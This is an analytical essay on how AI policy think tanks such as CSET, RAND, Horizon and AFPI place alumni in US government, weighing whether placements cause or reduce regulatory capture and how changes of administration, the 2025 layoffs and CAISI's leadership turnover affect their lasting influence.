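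Think tanks sometimes oppose the governments they hope to join. Levinson notes that the heads of CNAS, Brookings and the Council on Foreign Relations all criticised President Biden when he withdrew from Afghanistan in 2021. Only months earlier, CNAS had congratulated its alumni on their new jobs in his administration. In AI policy, CSET researchers warned the Commerce Department against a new control on cloud computing.

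These are only a few examples, and self-censorship leaves little evidence. A researcher could look for it by comparing a think tank's drafts with what it published, especially in the months before an election. If the drafts were more critical of the likely winner than the published versions, an alumni count would partly measure how agreeable the organisation had been.

### The case that placements reduce capture

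Supporters of placements reply that government is more likely to be captured without them. An agency that wants to write a rule on AI testing needs to know what the tests can detect, how long they take and how a company might cheat on them. If nobody in the agency knows, officials will ask the companies. The companies' answers may be true but leave out every option that would cost them money. An expert who doesn't work for a company can spot the omission. Remco Zwetsloot of Horizon told Politico that government offices need their own experts partly to keep corporate lobbying from overpowering them.

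Research on capture supports this reply. Congress passed a financial reform law in 2010 and left regulators to write the detailed rules. Kwak reports that the chair of one agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, said it had held 475 meetings in five months, more than 90% of them probably with large institutions or corporations. Consumer groups had campaigned for the law, but they could not hold as many meetings with regulators as the companies did. Kwak's proposed remedies include giving nonprofits full access to the regulatory process, hiring regulators from more varied backgrounds and employing official devil's advocates. Placements from think tanks could help with all three. In the model by Hübert and colleagues, too, an interest group usually loses influence when its expert joins the government.

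The shortage of technical staff in government is probably real. Founders Pledge, which was recommending a donation to Horizon at the time, reports that less than 1% of AI PhD graduates go into government. Agencies can also employ good AI staff without PhDs, so the figure is better evidence of how few specialists choose government than of how many it needs. But Politico found that critics of the network also blamed its growth on the lack of technical staff. The problem continued in June 2026, when Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that the head of policy at the Office of the National Cyber Director planned to leave, further reducing the administration's technical expertise.

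Companies are ready to advise candidates who lack independent advisers. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates on AI* that Anthropic is offering AI policy advice to candidates of both parties before the 2028 presidential election. Candidates without an independent adviser to check that advice would have to take more of it on trust.

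This is a strong argument for having independent experts in government, but it supports a particular placement only if the expert is independent. Someone who hopes to join Anthropic next year may be a poor check on Anthropic. It also matters that experts come from a variety of sources. Kwak expects nonprofits to guard against capture partly because they compete with one another, but Coefficient Giving has funded CSET, GovAI, IAPS, Horizon and RAND. Government could hire from all five and still get experts whose organizations have shared a funder.

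### How to tell the difference

The two accounts predict different things about an office after a fellow or former researcher arrives.

| What to check | If placements reduce capture | If placements cause capture |
|---|---|---|
| Technical wording in drafts | Less comes from companies, and no single outside group replaces them | More comes from the sponsor, its funder's other grantees or a favoured company |
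| Subjects the office works on | As many as before, or more | Fewer, and closer to the funder's interests |
| Advice on policies the funder or a likely future employer wants | Sometimes against | Almost always in favour |
| Views of people from the same programme | As varied as those of similar experts elsewhere | Noticeably more alike |

For the last two rows, the reported disagreements among Horizon's fellows and CSET's warning about cloud controls both fit the more favourable account. But the reports of disagreement are mostly anecdotal, and CSET's researchers were advising government from outside.

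Nobody seems to have checked the drafts. Horizon's matching process could allow a fair comparison, because some offices interview a fellow who then chooses another host. Those offices also wanted an AI expert, so they should resemble the ones that got one. Researchers could compare how much of the wording in each group's later drafts came from companies, think tanks or neither. They would need access to the drafts and enough offices that had no fellow from another programme.

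## What happens to placements when the government changes?

Most political appointees leave when a new president takes office, so the number of a think tank's alumni in government can drop suddenly even if its research hasn't changed. CSET's most senior White House alumni left this way in January 2025. Some of the policies they worked on remained. But the best-documented case of think tank influence on AI policy is RAND's role in President Biden's AI order, and that order lasted less than 15 months.

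### Who left and who stayed

Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, both formerly of CSET, worked in the White House until the Biden administration ended. Chhabra then joined Anthropic. Buchanan returned to university teaching and, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*, also became an adviser to Anthropic. The advisory role makes his career more like those that critics of the revolving door object to.

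One departure can lower the placement counts of several think tanks. Chhabra's USCC biography lists both a CSET fellowship and a director's job at Brookings, so each think tank had one fewer alumnus in government when he left.

RAND had little to lose by this measure, because Jason Matheny and Jeff Alstott had already left the White House to join it.

CSET's count would still include Emily Weinstein, who moved from the Commerce Department to a commission that advises Congress. Fellows in congressional offices also keep their positions when the president changes, and the Washington Examiner reports that many Horizon fellows receive full-time job offers after their fellowships. But congressional fellows and staff can lose their positions if the member they work for loses an election or the member's party loses its committee majorities, as the Democrats did in the Senate that same month.

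People in career posts are the hardest to trace. Agencies rarely announce that they have hired a junior civil servant, and none of the AI policy organisations appears to have published a list of alumni who kept career posts through the transition. Outsiders mostly see senior appointees leave, so the fall in placements probably looks steeper than it was.

Jade Leung, who helped found GovAI, joined the British government's AI taskforce under the Conservatives. After Labour won the July 2024 election, she stayed on and became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. British ministers bring in far fewer political appointees than American presidents do, so GovAI's placements in Britain can outlast CSET's in Washington even if both organisations chose and trained their people equally well.

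### The 2025 layoffs

A civil service job normally survives an election, but many AI specialists had just been hired when President Trump returned to office. President Biden had ordered a surge in AI hiring, and in April 2024 a government task force projected 750 new hires by September 2025. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) used federal job listings to measure the growth. In 2024, 318 technical roles called for AI skills, about 9% of all technical jobs, compared with none in 2016. About a quarter of the AI listings dated from 2024 or later.

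New federal employees usually serve at least a year on probation, during which an agency can dismiss them more easily. Many of the new AI staff were still on probation when large-scale layoffs began in February 2025. Firings and resignations then cut the federal workforce by about 250,000. Brookings does not estimate how many of the AI specialists left.

Experience didn't always protect people either. The government closed 18F, a small team that had built digital services for agencies, and reorganized the U.S. Digital Service to house the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which led the cuts.

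Suppose two equally able people finish the same fellowship and join the same agency, one in January 2023 and the other in March 2024. By February 2025, the first would probably have completed probation and the second would not have. If the agency dismissed only the second, the programme's placement count would fall because that person started later. The count would fall further for a programme that had placed most of its alumni in 2024 than for an older one, however good its training was.

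### Each party has its own think tanks

Think tanks supply both parties with staff and employ their former officials while the other party is in power. *Nonprofits in the Biden Administration* (2021), by the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that tracks nonprofits, reports that many Obama officials spent the first Trump presidency at think tanks and then returned to government. Antony Blinken became Secretary of State and Steve Ricchetti became counsellor to the president after each had been managing director of the Penn Biden Center, a foreign policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

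Veterans of Trump's first administration founded the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) after he lost the 2020 election. In *Mapping the Authoritarian Movement*, the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism, an advocacy group that opposes Trump's second administration, found 27 former AFPI officials serving in it. AFPI claims more than 96 alumni in the executive branch during 2025 and early 2026, with six of its leaders in the Cabinet.

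| Think tank | Administration | Count | Who compiled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | Biden | More than a dozen, from its foreign policy programme | Capital Research Center |
| CNAS | Biden | 11 experts, alumni and board members | CNAS |
| Center for American Progress | Biden | At least 60 people with ties to it | Business Insider, cited by Capital Research Center |
| Heritage Foundation | Trump, first term | 36 former staff or people it had paid | ProPublica |
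| Heritage Foundation | Trump, second term | 8 | Global Project Against Hate and Extremism |
| AFPI | Trump, second term | 27 | Global Project Against Hate and Extremism |
| AFPI | Trump, second term | More than 96 | AFPI |

The table is a poor basis for ranking think tanks. AFPI's own count is more than three times the advocacy group's, partly because the group looked only at senior leaders and board members. The group warns that its figures are probably too low. Heritage's apparent fall from 36 to 8 may also come from the change of method. The group separately found 17 officials who had contributed to the policy plan of Project 2025, which Heritage led. Avril Haines, Biden's Director of National Intelligence, appears in both the Brookings and CNAS counts.

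Early counts can also include nominees who never take office. Trump withdrew 54 nominations in the first year of his second term, about 12% of the total, according to Brookings' *Assessing President Trump's second-term staffing record* (2026).

AFPI's work before the inauguration is better evidence of influence than the number of its alumni in government. Brookings reports that Trump gave AFPI, Heritage and the Center for Renewing America key roles in planning his second administration. Michael Rigas, a leader of AFPI's transition project, interviewed candidates for government jobs and drafted executive orders for Trump, according to the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism. The planning seems to have sped up nominations. Trump made 289 in the first quarter of 2025, more than six times as many as in the same period of his first term.

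But Brookings also found that Trump's team valued loyalty above all else in choosing staff. A job at AFPI may have helped candidates largely by showing that they supported the president. An equally skilled researcher from a think tank that had staffed the Biden administration would have had a much smaller chance of being hired. The two think tanks' placement counts in 2025 would therefore depend more on who won the election than on how well each trained its people.

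Policy figures from the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) have a similar weakness. *Trump Administration Enacts or Advances Over 86% of America First Agenda* (2025) counts policies that the administration adopted or advanced "in whole or in part" within 100 days. AFPI later raised the figure to nearly 91%. As with Heritage's similar claim in Trump's first term, the overlap may only mean that the president already agreed with the think tank.

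Sending staff into an administration can also leave a think tank short of leaders. Bravender (2025) reported in *Trump-aligned think tank announces new roster for 2nd term* that AFPI had to refill its top ranks in March 2025. By June 2026, officials were leaving the administration for AFPI. Gillespie (2026) announced three such hires in *Senior ICE, DOJ, White House Officials Join America First Policy Institute*, including Todd Lyons, the former acting head of Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

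Dean Ball's career shows how short a placement can be. He was a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center before he became a senior adviser on AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to The Federalist Society's *Dean W. Ball* (2025). He left the same year he joined the office, moving to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank. A count of Mercatus alumni serving in government would have risen by one and fallen again within months.

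The administration published its AI Action Plan while Ball was at the White House. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball to Join FAI as Senior Fellow*, he called it the most ambitious US technology policy agenda in decades. The plan remained after he left, so a count of alumni still in government would miss whatever he contributed to it.

### When an affiliation becomes a liability

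An employer that helps someone get a government job under one president can be a reason to reject or remove them under the next. The clearest recent example in AI involves a company, not a think tank. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, the government's AI testing body. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House had only just realised he had worked at Anthropic.

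The department gave a different account to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still in the hiring process when the department picked Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

The timing makes the press explanation believable. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had declared the company a "supply chain risk".

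If the reports are right, someone can lose a technical post because of a past employer, even when the experience is directly relevant. Burns had worked at two of the companies whose models CAISI tests. But his case doesn't show that the administration would reject someone for having worked at CSET or RAND, because its dispute was with Anthropic and Burns had come from companies rather than think tanks.

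The risk to think tank alumni is indirect. An official looking for links to Anthropic could find one in many AI policy careers. Chhabra and Buchanan both have ties to the company now, Matheny used to be one of its trustees, and a main donor to Coefficient Giving invested in it. Some alumni might respond by leaving a fellowship off their public profiles, which would lower a count based on those profiles even if nobody had left government.

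Fall had no obvious problem of this kind. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He still resigned in July 2026 after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and the head of CAISI's parent agency became acting director. Ties to an unpopular company therefore can't explain all of CAISI's turnover.

High turnover is common even without an election. Just under 30% of Trump's most senior White House staff left their posts in 2025, according to Brookings, although some of them were promoted. If the same share left every year, about a quarter of the original group would remain after four years. Axios reported that by June 2026 David Sacks had stepped back and Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave, the two Silicon Valley figures who had shaped the administration's AI agenda.

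### What outlasts a placement

The next president can revoke an executive order with a signature. Trump rescinded Biden's AI order soon after returning to office (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*). This also removed the provisions RAND had contributed to. A count of RAND alumni in government would not have shown RAND's influence on the order, or the loss of that influence when the order was rescinded.

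*Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump signed an order in June 2026 asking AI developers to submit new models for voluntary review. The order was weaker than Biden's reporting rules, but it again gave the government a way to examine powerful models. RAND may have helped make the idea of government review familiar. But officials were also worried by then about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial system, and that worry alone may explain the change.

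The restrictions on selling advanced chips to China lasted longer. Trump's administration dropped Biden's January 2025 framework for chip exports to most countries, and Sacks pushed for looser controls, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. But the government kept restricting China's access to advanced chips, and in November 2026 it extended the limits to chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Individual limits have changed since 2022, but the policy was still in place almost two years after Chhabra and Buchanan left the White House.

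The controls were harder to remove partly because they were regulations, which an agency normally has to replace with another published rule. They also had support in both parties, which makes it harder to credit CSET's alumni with them. RAND has a stronger claim to credit for the reporting rules in Biden's order, but those are no longer in force. A think tank may therefore deserve the least credit for the policies that last longest.

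An office can also survive a change of government, but its work may change. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let the institute test their models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). She left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic the next month. The administration renamed the institute CAISI that June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" would no longer limit innovators.

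In June 2026 Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to the company's Fable and Mythos models being taken offline. Fall, CAISI's director at the time, held technical meetings in Washington during the dispute, according to Axios. The government had kept a team at CAISI that could discuss the models' safety, although the team's first director now worked for Anthropic.

By November, however, the institute had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). In June, Senator Ted Budd had written to the White House about reports that officials had ordered the institute to stop publishing its test results (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The institute's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

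The administration renamed the institute again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress the institute's findings, while supporters hope that being closer to the president will bring it more attention and money.

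A think tank alumnus who worked at the institute from 2024 to late 2026 would count as one placement, even though in that time the institute changed its name, stopped publishing its findings and became less independent of the White House.

Officials can also leave behind colleagues who know how to do the work. The 2025 cuts weakened this legacy because agencies lost people who had spent years persuading them to modernise. The administration has since started recruiting technologists for fixed terms, but Brookings warns that staff who dislike a change can wait for the technologists to leave. Sponsored fellows who stay for a year or two face the same problem. They have a better chance of changing how an office works if they become permanent employees or train permanent staff.

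Written guidance depends less on who stays in government. A new official can follow a testing manual without having met its author, provided that the office keeps the manual and still wants to run the tests. Think tanks could learn more about their alumni's lasting effect by asking those who leave government which rules, manuals and procedures they helped write, then checking a year later which ones their former offices still use.
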